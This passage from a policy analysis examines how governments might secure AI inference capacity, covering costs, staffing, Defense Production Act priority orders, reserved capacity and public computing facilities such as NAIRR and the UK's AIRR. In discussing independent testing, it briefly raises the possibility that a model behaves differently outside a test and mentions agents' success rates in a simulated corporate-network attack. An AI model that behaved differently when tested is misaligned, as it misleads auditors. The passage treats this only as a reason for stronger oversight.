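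Suppose an agency's 10,000 staff each ask 20 questions per working day, at the 2,000 tokens per question and \$10 per million tokens assumed earlier. At half price, this would cost \$500,000 a year. If AI agents did the same tasks using 5 to 30 times as many tokens, it would cost \$2.5 million to \$15 million a year. The average AI contract outside the Defense Department is worth about \$2.5 million in total, so many agencies would run out of money while OpenAI still had tokens to sell.

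Falling prices could help agencies afford these agents. McKinsey estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen about tenfold per year. If that continued for another year and suppliers passed on the saving, the same agents would cost between \$250,000 and \$1.5 million. Agencies that want each new frontier model would benefit less because, as Leicht argues, the price of the best capabilities is rising.

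Budgets are therefore likely to become the binding constraint for civilian agencies that adopt agents widely. This is still a forecast. Blake names no agency that has cut its use because of price, and one that did might only be dropping work that was never worth the cost.

### Staff who can direct agents

Staff shortages are harder to fix with a contract. Nextgov reported in May that Tech Force, a federal programme that aimed to hire 1,000 technologists, had hired 10. If one person could direct ten agents, those recruits could run 100. 1% of a large developer's output would support 2,000 agents, which would take 200 people to run.

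Even the NSA, which has more technical experts than most agencies, needed help with Mythos. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers showing NSA officials how to use the model and build applications with it. This arrangement suggests a partial remedy for a shortage of expertise, because a supplier can lend staff sooner than an agency can recruit them.

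Finding security flaws creates work for people. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic says the bottleneck in cybersecurity has moved to verifying, disclosing and fixing them. More inference would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws, except where agents can write and test the fixes.

These reports make a shortage of skill plausible, but they don't prove that it limited the use of AI anywhere. Tech Force's 10 recruits are a tiny part of the federal technical workforce, and the NSA may have wanted Anthropic's engineers because the model was new.

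### How to tell which limit is binding

An agency could answer many of these questions from records that it or its supplier probably already keeps. Services throttle users by refusing or delaying their requests, so the agency could start by counting refused requests. It could also count unused quota, meaning the tokens it was allowed to use in a given period but did not.

| Requests throttled | Share of quota used | Likely limit |
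|---|---|---|
| Many | Nearly all | Capacity or budget |
| Many | Little | Capacity at busy times |
| Few | Little | Staff, skill or a lack of suitable work |
| None, because staff cannot use the model | None | Permission or approval |

Daily averages can hide a shortage. Suppose an agency has a quota of 100,000 tokens per second. It needs 10,000 for 23 hours of the day and 300,000 for one hour, during a cyberattack. Over the day it uses only 14% of its quota, yet during the attack the service rejects two-thirds of the agency's demand. The agency should therefore track usage and throttled requests hour by hour. It should also ask staff which tasks they have stopped attempting, because people who know that their quota is small send fewer requests.

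Usage figures don't show whether an agency is limited by capacity or by budget. The agency can find out by offering to pay more for a faster or larger service, because it lacks capacity only if the supplier still has none to sell. An agency that could pay more and chooses not to probably has enough already. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July, many subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limits, and after a week they had to buy credits to use it. Subscribers who ran out and could have bought credits were limited by money rather than capacity.

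If an agency divides the time from a model's release to its authorisation into stages, it can also see what caused the delay. A delay of 26 days might include ten days of security review, five of waiting for a contract and eleven of waiting for chips. The whole delay would look like an approval problem to outsiders, even though the longest part was caused by a shortage of chips.

An experiment would be more reliable than any of these signs. For a month, the agency could double the token quota for some teams, give others an extra trained operator, change nothing for the rest, and compare how much useful work each group finished. If output rose only in the teams with extra tokens, capacity would be the binding constraint. The experiment would cost little where the supplier had tokens to spare.

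Of the 3 million people entitled to use GenAI.mil in September, roughly a million had not used it, even by the higher of the two official counts. A larger supply of tokens would have made little difference to them.

### Limits that bind in sequence

People who stress capacity can reasonably reply that limits bind one after another. While $P$ or $A$ is zero, nobody can observe how many agents the tokens would have supported, so a year of disputes over permission is little evidence about whether capacity was adequate. Once an agency has permission, approval and skilled staff, its use grows until it reaches another limit, which may well be the supply of tokens. The public record also favours those who doubt that capacity is the main limit, because the press covers withdrawn models but not throttled requests.

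Events at the Pentagon partly fit this order. GenAI.mil was already in wide use and had just added two more models when Stanley complained about capacity, although the real shortage may have been money.

Some limits also take much longer to loosen than others. The government lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 eleven days after NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to it, and GPT-5.6 reached agencies within four weeks of its release. A classified data centre takes far longer to plan, fund and build. A government that orders computing capacity only once a shortage is limiting its use of AI could be short for years, so it may have to buy capacity while something else is still the limit.

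Spending heavily on chips is risky, because passing the earlier limits once does not remove them. Each new model needs its own approval, and a dispute can end an agency's permission for a model it has used for months. Recruiting and training staff is also slow. If a government spends heavily on chips but hires technologists at Tech Force's early pace, the chips could be ready long before the people are.

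Which limit an agency reaches first also depends on its network. A civilian agency that buys GPT-5.6 as an ordinary cloud service draws on a large commercial supply, and would probably run out of money or trained staff before computing capacity. An intelligence agency on an isolated network can use only the chips already installed there, so it may run short of capacity as soon as it has signed the contract.

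## Reserved capacity and priority orders in private data centres

A government that wants capacity ready before it runs short does not have to build a data centre. It can secure computing in data centres that companies own, in three main ways:

- With a standing reservation, a company sets aside a fixed amount of computing, and the government pays for it all year whether or not it uses it.
- With a displacement right, the company sells that computing to other customers but agrees to hand it over in an emergency. The government pays for what it uses, and perhaps a smaller yearly fee for the right itself.
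- With a priority order, the government needs no earlier agreement. The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, lets it place orders that a supplier must fill before those of other customers.

A company can refuse to sell a reservation or a displacement right, but it can refuse a priority order only on a few legal grounds.

### What it costs to be ready

Suppose an agency wants 1,000 H100-equivalents available in case of a cyberattack. At the rate DeepSeek achieved in 2025, they would produce about 1.07 million tokens per second, enough for some 21,000 agents at 50 tokens per second each. A larger frontier model would support fewer. The price of \$1.50 per chip-hour used earlier dates from 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of a 30% rise by May 2026 brings it to about \$2. A year's reservation would then cost:

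$$1{,}000 \text{ chips} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times \$2 = \$17.5 \text{ million}$$

If the agency uses the chips 20% of the time, it pays \$10 for each chip-hour it uses.

Two weeks of emergency use is 336 hours, which would cost \$672,000 at the ordinary price. A supplier that has to interrupt service to its other customers would want more, so the table's last row assumes double the ordinary price during the emergency, plus a yearly fee equal to 10% of the cost of a reservation.

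| Arrangement | Chip-hours used | Yearly cost | Cost per chip-hour used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation, used 20% of the time | 1,752,000 | \$17.5 million | \$10.00 |
| Displacement for two weeks, ordinary price | 336,000 | \$0.7 million | \$2.00 |
| Displacement for two weeks, double price and yearly fee | 336,000 | \$3.1 million | \$9.21 |

On the last set of assumptions, the displacement right costs less than a fifth as much as the reservation, but each hour of use costs nearly the same. The agency saves money mainly because it uses less computing. A formula allows a comparison at equal use:

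$$\frac{\text{cost of displacement right}}{\text{cost of reservation}} = s + mu$$

Here $s$ is the yearly fee as a share of the reservation's cost, $m$ is the emergency price as a multiple of the ordinary price, and $u$ is the share of the year in which the agency uses the chips. With $s$ at 0.1 and $m$ at 2, the displacement right is cheaper than the reservation if the agency uses the chips for less than 45% of the year, or about 164 days. At 20% use, or 73 days, it would cost half as much as the reservation, but few suppliers would agree to that many days of emergency use for such a small fee.

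An agency can combine reserved capacity with displacement rights. The agency in the earlier example needed 10,000 tokens per second on an ordinary day, or about 10 chips at DeepSeek's rate, and 300,000 during an attack, or about 280 chips. Reserving all 280 would cost \$4.9 million a year. If attacks took up 100 hours a year, reserving 10 chips and holding displacement rights over the other 270 would cost about \$0.76 million.

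The case for a full reservation is stronger if the agency can find work for the idle chips. It has already paid for them, so it could have agents search its own networks for flaws and stop that work when something urgent comes up. At 80% use, each chip-hour of work would cost \$2.50. Suppliers also tend to give discounts for long commitments, and a fixed price would have protected the agency from the 2026 increase.

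For the Defense Department, \$17.5 million is a small sum, about 0.24% of the \$7.2 billion that agencies had committed to AI contracts, but for a civilian agency it is seven times the value of an average AI contract.

### How a priority order works

Suppose the Defense Department needs a million tokens per second from a commercial model for two weeks, and the supplier has already promised all its capacity to others. The department could place a priority order, which officials call a rated order.

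The government would first need to find that the work serves national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president give contracts priority when he or she "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so defending water utilities from hackers should qualify. Presidents have delegated most of this work to departments. A department decides once that a programme serves national defence, and its contracting officers can then place rated orders for that programme.

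The Research Service says the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. It presents these two findings as conditions on any use of Title I, but the Act's text requires them only for controlling the general distribution of a material. On that wording, the department could order tokens for its own cyber defence without the findings, but would need them to divide the whole supply of frontier inference among customers.

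The order must then carry a rating. Under the Commerce Department's rules, which cover most industrial goods and services, a DO rating puts an order ahead of all unrated orders. A DX rating, which the Defense Department's leaders reserve for a few programmes, also puts it ahead of DO orders. The order also needs a signature and a specific delivery date, not "as soon as possible". An order for inference would presumably have to give a start time, an end time and a number of tokens per second.

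A supplier that can meet the delivery date must accept the order, even if it has to postpone work for other customers. If it cannot, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, so a two-week emergency could end before the answer arrived. Orders for emergency preparedness can require an answer in as little as six hours. The fine for wilfully disobeying is at most \$10,000, which is little to a large company, but the Act also allows up to a year in prison.

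A supplier with a rated order must pass the rating on to any of its own suppliers that it needs to fill the order. A developer that runs its model on Amazon's chips could therefore place a rated order with Amazon for more of them. The rules let the developer decide whose work to postpone, so it might interrupt paying customers to protect its own research.

The government must pay for what it orders, so a priority order does not help an agency that has run out of money. The supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but it may reject the order if the government will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale.

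Finally, the Act protects the supplier from other customers' claims. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A displacement right gives no such protection, so the company would have to write the possibility of interruption into its other customers' contracts, as cloud companies already do when they sell spare capacity at a discount, or risk breaching them. A government could get the advantages of both by agreeing on the amounts and procedures beforehand and issuing a rated order in an emergency.

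The government has already used the Act to prioritize urgent work. Its response to COVID-19 under Presidents Trump and Biden included giving priority to vaccine-related contracts, according to the Research Service.

### Whether the Act covers computing and models

On the broad reading, the Act clearly covers cloud computing and model services. Title I covers services and facilities as well as materials, and the Act defines services to include work needed for national defence programmes. Renting out chips and selling tokens are ordinary commercial services, and no other department's priority rules cover them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used the Act to make developers report on their largest training runs. That is a weak precedent for priority orders, because it relied on a separate power to gather information and President Trump rescinded the executive order in 2025.

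On a narrow reading, Congress wrote the Act for factories and physical supplies, and names a new resource when it wants to include one. In testimony about the Act's history, the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that lawmakers once designated energy as a strategic and critical material subject to Title I. They have not done this for computing. The difference is weak evidence for the narrow reading, because Congress may have designated energy to settle that it was critical enough for Title I, rather than whether it was a material.

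The broad reading is more convincing for rented chips than for models. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not sell. A supplier can also refuse to provide something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. These exceptions give a developer different objections depending on what the government orders:

| What the government orders | Why the Act would cover it | The supplier's best objection |
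|---|---|---|
| Time on rented chips | Cloud companies sell it every day | It cannot meet the delivery date |
| Tokens from a released model | The developer already sells them | The government will not accept its usual terms |
| Tokens from an unreleased model | The work serves national defence | The model is only for its own use |
| A copy of a closed model's weights | The government needs to run the model on its own network | It does not sell copies of the weights |

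The exception for a supplier's own use could leave governments with access to fewer models than developers have. Tim Kosiba of the NSA wants access to every model, but a priority order may not cover those that developers keep to themselves. The government could argue that an unreleased model is only a newer version of a service the company already sells, and a court might have to decide.

The second row of the table raises the question behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If a developer's usual terms forbid using its model for mass surveillance, the government could argue that "terms of sale" covers only matters such as price and delivery. The developer could argue that its usage rules are part of what it sells. A priority order would quickly get the government more tokens from a company that is willing to sell them. Using one to settle a disagreement over what the tokens may be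 used for would be slow.

### The Act's repeated expiry dates

In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but most of its powers were due to expire on 11 December. Congress has recently kept it alive through short extensions:

- On 30 September 2025, most of the Act's powers lapsed. Congress later revived them until 30 January 2026.
- In December 2025, the annual defence authorisation law moved the date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).
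- In September 2026, a stopgap funding law moved it to 11 December. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the clause, which changes the expiry date in the Act itself.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend stopgap funding to 19 March 2027. The Act would still lapse unless Congress also changed its separate expiry date.

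According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones during the 2025 lapse. But they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating and let them choose the quantity later. An agency that expects to need inference in an emergency would therefore do well to sign such a contract while the Act is in force, even if it orders nothing at first. The protection from other customers' claims does not expire.

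A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the DPA to September 2031 but let the president use Title I's priority powers only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, and it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The Research Service says these conditions could restrict the president. They might not restrict him much, because dozens of declared national emergencies are already in effect, some of them decades old. However, a court could ask whether an order really addressed one of them.

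### What the US government has adopted

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for something close to displacement rights. A provision quoted in DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) tells the Defense Department to prioritise agreements with cloud companies and other operators of computing infrastructure. To prepare the department for a major conflict, the agreements would promise it "priority access to computing resources" during a national emergency.

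The provision sets no deadline and no amount of computing. DefenseScoop notes that the plan does not explicitly assign any of its new tasks to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, the obvious candidate. The provision also leaves "national emergency" undefined. If any declared emergency counted, the department could invoke its rights on almost any day, and suppliers would charge more as a result. The department could not use those rights when criminals attacked a city's water system if the term covered only major wars.

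Two other parts of the plan bear on whether the agreements are worth having. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, says that the bottleneck for AI, particularly in large organisations, is slow adoption rather than the availability of models and tools. This supports the view that capacity is not the government's main problem. The plan also proposes spot and forward markets for computing, mainly to help start-ups and academics who cannot afford long contracts. In a forward market, a buyer agrees today on the price and amount of something to be delivered later. An agency could use one to buy capacity for a planned audit or an election without reserving it all year or displacing other users, but a forward contract would not help with an unexpected attack.

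On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the national security directive that told agencies to use several AI suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives two White House officials 90 days to develop a roadmap for "adequate access to advanced computing resources" across the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The roadmap should include new high-security computing facilities and a test range for AI, if Congress funds them. The memorandum does not define "adequate" or mention priority access or reserved capacity in private data centres. The only reserve it creates is a group of outside AI experts who could help the government when needed. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not explain how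 that reserve would work.

The roadmap was due by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether officials finished it, and they may have done so without outsiders knowing, because the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it. It is also unclear whether the Defense Department has signed any of the agreements that the Action Plan called for. Cameron Stanley complained in September that the Pentagon lacked capacity, which suggests that neither document had solved the problem by then.

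NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which military personnel depend. This instruction could affect capacity more than the roadmap does. A company that runs a model for the government in its own data centre can always slow it down, whatever the contract says. If officials take the instruction literally, renting capacity in a company's data centre will not be enough, and they will need copies of the models on machines the government controls.

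Funding restrictions may also delay any new reservation. The stopgap law that extended the Defense Production Act bars the Defense Department from starting projects that had no funding in the previous year, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The law exempts up to \$2.85 billion for national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks. A new reservation for unclassified cyber defence might have to wait for a full-year budget, depending on how officials categorise it.

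### Chips without a model

An agency can use reserved chips for frontier work only if it is allowed to run a frontier model on them. The Action Plan's provision covers computing infrastructure and does not mention models. An agency with rights to a cloud company's chips could run only the models that the company offers or whose weights are public. The agency's own rules might also exclude some of those models, as the Defense Department's ban on Anthropic excluded Claude.

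An agency must keep paying for reserved chips even while it lacks permission to use the model it reserved them for. NSA analysts learned that they were losing Mythos 5 eleven days before the government lifted the model's export controls. If the agency had reserved 1,000 chips for that model alone, it would have paid about \$528,000 over those days. It could have recovered some of that value by running other models on the chips, which is a good reason not to tie a reservation to one developer.

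The weights also have to be approved and installed before the emergency starts. Security approval takes much longer than copying the weights, which takes about half a minute for a 400-gigabyte model on a 100-gigabit-per-second link. GPT-5.6 took at least 23 days to reach agencies through a product that already had approval, so a two-week emergency could have ended before they could use it. An agency with displacement rights should therefore have each new model approved and installed as it comes out, even if it doesn't need the model yet.

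The reserved chips also have to suit the model. Reserving older chips would not have helped the intelligence agencies in May, when the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Grace Blackwell chips.

Displacement rights are least useful on classified networks. An agency cannot move secret work into an ordinary commercial data centre. In an isolated data centre, the only customers it could displace are other agencies. Intelligence agencies therefore need standing reservations or their own machines. Displacement rights suit unclassified work, such as finding and fixing flaws in the networks of hospitals and water companies.

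A right to reserved capacity may still fail if the supplier has sold the same chips to several agencies. If ten agencies held rights over the same 1,000 chips and all invoked them during one national attack, each would get 100. Priority orders have a similar weakness, because DO orders rank equally with one another. A contract could limit how many times the supplier may sell the same capacity. The agency could also run drills to check whether staff can log in, whether the model is installed and how quickly the supplier can move other customers off the chips. At the double price assumed earlier, a two-hour drill on all 1,000 chips every quarter would cost about \$32,000 a year.

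Suppliers can probably free the chips quickly, since DeepSeek and OpenAI already switch many of their own chips between uses. Getting permission and approval looks harder.

### Work that has no emergency

Emergency rights don't help with work that has to continue all year. The clearest example is checking a developer's research as it happens. A government that could call on extra capacity for two weeks would have it for less than 4% of the year, and a declared emergency might not coincide with the developer's riskiest research.

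A standing reservation suits this work because the chips are rarely idle. With constant use, $u$ is 1, and the earlier formula gives $0.1 + 2 = 2.1$, so displacement rights would cost more than twice as much as a reservation even if a supplier allowed permanent use. The 2,000 agents in the earlier checking example would need about 93 chips at DeepSeek's rate, and reserving them would cost \$1.6 million a year. A larger model would need more chips, and using a closed model would require its developer's consent.

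Priority orders could in principle support continuous oversight under the present Act, which does not require an emergency. The Defense Department already puts priority ratings on ordinary weapons contracts. Officials would have to argue that checking an AI company's research promotes national defence, which would be easier for research on cyberattacks than on customer service. If the House bill became law, they would also have to tie the checking to a declared emergency or disaster. A civilian regulator would find this harder, because it would probably need a defence or homeland security department to decide that its work qualified.

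## Public computing facilities

A government with reserved chips or a priority order still depends on a private company to keep the machines running. It can reduce that dependence with a public computing facility, which the government owns or commissions and where public bodies allocate computing time. Other customers cannot outbid the government for such a machine, and a supplier cannot switch the chips to a training run.

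Public facilities could also serve bodies outside the security agencies. The Defense Department holds nearly 99% of the potential value of federal AI contracts. A state regulator, a city water utility or a university laboratory has a far smaller budget, but could use a facility that provided free computing time.

Independent testing is another reason for public computing facilities. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that when outside auditors reach a model through the developer's own service, the developer may monitor them and can withdraw their access. The auditors often cannot tell which version they are testing, or whether it behaves differently outside the test. Developers sometimes give auditors credits worth \$1,000 or more. At the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the Zero Energy network, \$1,000 would pay for five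 full runs, whereas AISI did 12.

On a public machine, testers could keep one copy of a model, repeat a test as often as they liked and keep their methods private. They would still need a way to check that their copy matched the model the developer was selling or using internally.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American scheme for sharing AI computing with civilian researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and models in two and a half years.

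NAIRR mostly matches applicants with machines that universities and national laboratories already run, or with time and credits that companies donate. Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describes how it allocates them:

1. A research team submits a proposal of up to three pages, with a calculation of how much computing it needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess the proposal, in rounds held about once a month.
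3. A committee that includes every resource provider matches the successful proposals to machines. It may change the amount or the machine.
4. Successful applicants hear within three months.
5. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks, and the team must use its time within 12 months.

A quicker route offers up to three months on a single system and promises a review within two weeks. Even a review that fast would have been too slow for AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

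ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists federal, state, local and tribal agencies among eligible applicants. But the work must be research or teaching with an AI component, and the team must make its results openly available. A city that wanted to use AI agents to search its water system for security flaws could hardly meet the second condition, because publishing the flaws could help attackers.

The machines are also small. Dahan lists 1,360 H100 or similar chips across five systems, and a larger number of older chips. That is less than 0.1% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. NAIRR's users also share some of these systems with other programmes.

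For access to closed models, NAIRR relies on donors' goodwill, which public ownership is supposed to make unnecessary. Donations listed by NSF include access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change, and up to \$1 million in OpenAI credits for research on AI safety and AI's effects on society. At the August 2026 rate, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of inference use would have used \$1 million of inference in 143 days. Donors can also stop giving. In January 2026, Dahan listed the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause".

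In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center \$35 million over five years to set up a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new center will run a single national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, train users and turn the pilot into a permanent service. It will add little computing, because the terms in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) rule out spending the money on acquiring or operating the machines researchers use, or on competitions to fund new ones. More computing would have to come from separate appropriations or donors.

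### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK has put more of its money into new machines. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with £250 million and two supercomputers. According to the UK government, Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Dawn, at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. By November 2026 the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page listed a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, alongside Isambard-AI.

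A GH200 contains the same generation of GPU as an H100, so Isambard-AI has roughly 5,400 H100-equivalents. That is four times the number of H100-class chips in NAIRR, but 0.3% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an evaluation of the scheme by the consultancy London Economics. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, though receiving it free gave them a reason to report favourably. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but by the end the consultants saw signs that it was beginning to limit demand, as Sovereign AI, a government venture fund, started giving computing time to start-ups. This fits the argument that a shortage of capacity appears only once users have access.

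A presentation by Alam (2026) sets a target of "days to weeks" from idea to access, but AIRR exists for research and development. ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* describes a 2026 call that was open to the public sector and covered fundamental research, feasibility studies, industrial research and experimental development. Under those rules, a ministry could use Isambard-AI to test whether agents can process benefit claims, but not to process the claims themselves.

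The government has committed £1 billion to expand the UK's public computing twentyfold in five years. The consultancy Technopolis forecasts that demand will grow about thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion. The forecast is hard to believe because its starting figure is equivalent to around 4 million H100s running all year, more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind had between them at the end of 2025.

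### Computing for projects and computing for agents

A scientific allocation gives a team a set number of chip-hours to use over several months. Supercomputer operators usually put each job in a queue, start it when enough chips are free and end it at a time limit. This works well for a simulation, because its result doesn't depend on when it runs. But an agency that uses AI agents against an active intruder needs a steady flow of tokens as soon as the agents start work.

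The amounts in a large scientific award would often be enough. A 2026 call from the UK government offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI, over 6 or 12 months. Spread evenly over a year, the largest award comes to:

$$\frac{1{,}400{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}}{8{,}760 \text{ hours}} \approx 160 \text{ GPUs}$$

At the rate DeepSeek achieved in 2025, 160 GPUs would produce about 171,000 tokens per second, enough for some 3,400 agents at 50 tokens per second each. That is more than the 2,000 agents in the earlier example of a government with 1% of a large developer's output. But if the project instead got 1,600 GPUs from the queue for a tenth of the time, it would use the same allocation and have no agents the rest of the time.

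Some public systems treat continuous services separately from ordinary research. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* directs projects that mainly need permanently running cloud machines to a separate application process. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility runs language models itself and offers them to researchers through an inference service. The service also serves the American Science Cloud, which links the Department of Energy's laboratories.

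Such a service could run on a small share of a machine. One per cent of Isambard-AI, about 54 chips, could support nearly 1,200 agents at DeepSeek's rate. Those chips would be unavailable for other science, even when few agents are running, but an operator could recover most of that lost capacity by running interruptible jobs on idle chips.

### Buying chips under the Defense Production Act

Most of NAIRR's limits come from a lack of money for hardware. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Dodge (2024) argues that a president could buy chips for a public cloud even if Congress provided no money specifically for one. The cloud would mainly serve government at first and might later open to outside researchers. Dodge suggests building it out of the NAIRR pilot.

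The proposal relies on Title III of the Act, which deals with purchases. Title I, which covers priority orders, would only put the government ahead of other buyers for scarce chips. Title III lets the president buy an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item" for government use or resale, to build up domestic industry that is essential for national defence. Dodge argues that AI chips qualify because military AI systems need them. Congress also extended the Act's definition of national defence to critical infrastructure in 2003, with computer systems in mind, and the government already counts information technology as a critical sector.

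The president would have to find that the chips are essential to national defence, that the market would not otherwise supply enough of them, and that buying them under Title III is the most practical and cost-effective remedy. Congress must also approve purchases above \$50 million. But presidents can waive these requirements, and often do, either in a national emergency or by finding that a shortfall would severely impair national defence.

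The argument that chips are an industrial resource is fairly strong, but the purpose of the purchase is easier to attack. A critic could say that buying finished chips, most of them made in Taiwan, uses industrial capacity without adding any in the United States. The best reply is that the public cloud would itself be the new domestic capability, though this suits a cloud for defending networks better than one for scientists in general. Dodge also argues that AI chips serve the Act's aim of promoting renewable energy because AI can help to site wind and solar farms. This adds little, since the chips also consume a lot of electricity.

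Money would limit the plan more than the law would. The fund that pays for Title III purchases can hold no more than \$750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation, and Congress put \$588 million into it in 2024. Dodge gives a price of up to \$30,000 for an H100, and at that top price \$750 million would buy 25,000 of them. They would match Equinox's computing capacity, or 1.4% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but buying them would leave nothing for buildings, networking, electricity or the other industries that the fund supports. Without a waiver, the limit would be \$50 million, enough for about 1,700 H100s.

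Dodge recommends raising both limits or giving chips an exemption of several hundred million dollars. Congress has granted exemptions before, including one of \$200 million for electronics that can withstand radiation. Either option also depends on Congress renewing the Act, since Title III was due to expire in December.

### Getting a frontier model onto a public machine

A public cloud would still need the developer's weights to run a closed model, and nothing in Title III requires the developer to supply them. The government can ask the developer to run the model on the public machine or to install a sealed copy that government staff operate, or it can use an open-weight model.

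| | Developer runs it | Sealed copy | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | Developer or government | Depends on who controls the keys | Government |
| Whether the developer can see requests | Yes, unless the design prevents it | No, if the system is isolated | No |
| How new versions arrive | The developer installs them | Each needs delivery and approval | Staff download them |
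| What testers can examine | Mainly the model's answers | Mainly the model's answers | Answers and weights |

If the developer runs the model, its engineers can keep it up to date and use the chips efficiently. The government gains control over capacity because nobody else can take the machines, but it has little control over whether it may use the model, since the developer can withdraw the model after a dispute.

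For a sealed copy, the developer delivers encrypted weights, which the chips decrypt only inside protected memory that the machine's operators cannot read. Before a chip receives the key, a check must confirm that it is running approved software. If that check requires the developer's own server, the developer can withhold the key the next time the machine restarts, so the government gains little from having the copy. If the government can complete the check alone, it can keep running the model through any dispute, but the developer must then rely on the protection holding for years on hardware that somebody else could take apart. A developer might accept this for an older model and refuse it for its newest one.

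Closed models can run on government machines. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The secure facilities that NSPM-11 calls for could host more such installations. One might have spared the NSA some of its trouble with Mythos 5 in June 2026, because the operators of a government facility, unlike Anthropic, already know their users' nationalities.

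Open-weight models almost entirely avoid the problem of permission. Tan and colleagues note, however, that a licence may still be revocable, as the one for Meta's Llama models is, and that a company can stop releasing new models at any time. A government would keep the copies it had, but they would become outdated.

Open-weight models have also been weaker. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, while the best closed models finished six or seven. Developers have since released new models of both kinds, so the gap may have changed.

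Extra capacity can make up for some of this. If Kimi K3's attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

That is about what the best closed models achieved in a single attempt. On this test, a public machine with ten times as much inference compute would roughly close the gap, although one success in ten attempts is weak evidence for a 10% success rate. More attempts would not help on tasks that the weaker model never completes.

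Open weights also leave more work for the agency. Tan and colleagues argue that downloaded weights lack much of what makes a commercial service useful, such as connections to tools, guaranteed uptime and regular updates. They add that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and poorly funded groups cannot sustain long testing programmes. Staff at a public facility would have to do this work, and governments already struggle to hire people who can do it.

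A government could train its own frontier model, but that takes far more computing than running one. European public supercomputers have trained many models for particular languages. Tan and colleagues say this split scarce public resources among so many projects that none had enough computing to reach the frontier.

### What happens to a fixed facility's share

An H100 bought for \$30,000 costs as much as renting one for 15,000 hours at \$2 an hour, or about 21 months of constant use. After that, owning the chip starts to look cheaper than renting, but electricity, buildings, staff and idle time all delay the break-even date. By then, newer chips may do the same work for much less, as the 24-fold difference in output between the B300 and the H100 suggests. Owning chips helps during shortages, since a government that already had them would have avoided the 2026 rise in rental prices.

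Public projects also tend to be slow. London Economics called the speed of AIRR's set-up "remarkable" because government infrastructure typically takes several years. Title III could speed up the purchase because, as Dodge notes, it lets the government bypass ordinary procurement rules, but it would not shorten the wait for a building or a power connection.

Developers keep growing during the wait. If they kept up the fourfold growth that Epoch AI expects of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and a public facility's own computing grew by a factor of $g$ each year, its size relative to a developer's after $t$ years would be:

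$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = \text{initial share} \times \left(\frac{g}{4}\right)^t$$

A facility that never expands has $g = 1$ and keeps a quarter of its initial share after one year and a sixteenth after two. In those two years, Equinox would fall from 1.4% of OpenAI's computing to less than 0.1%. The decline starts when the government fixes the size of the machine, so a project that takes two years to build has lost fifteen-sixteenths of its planned share before anyone uses it.

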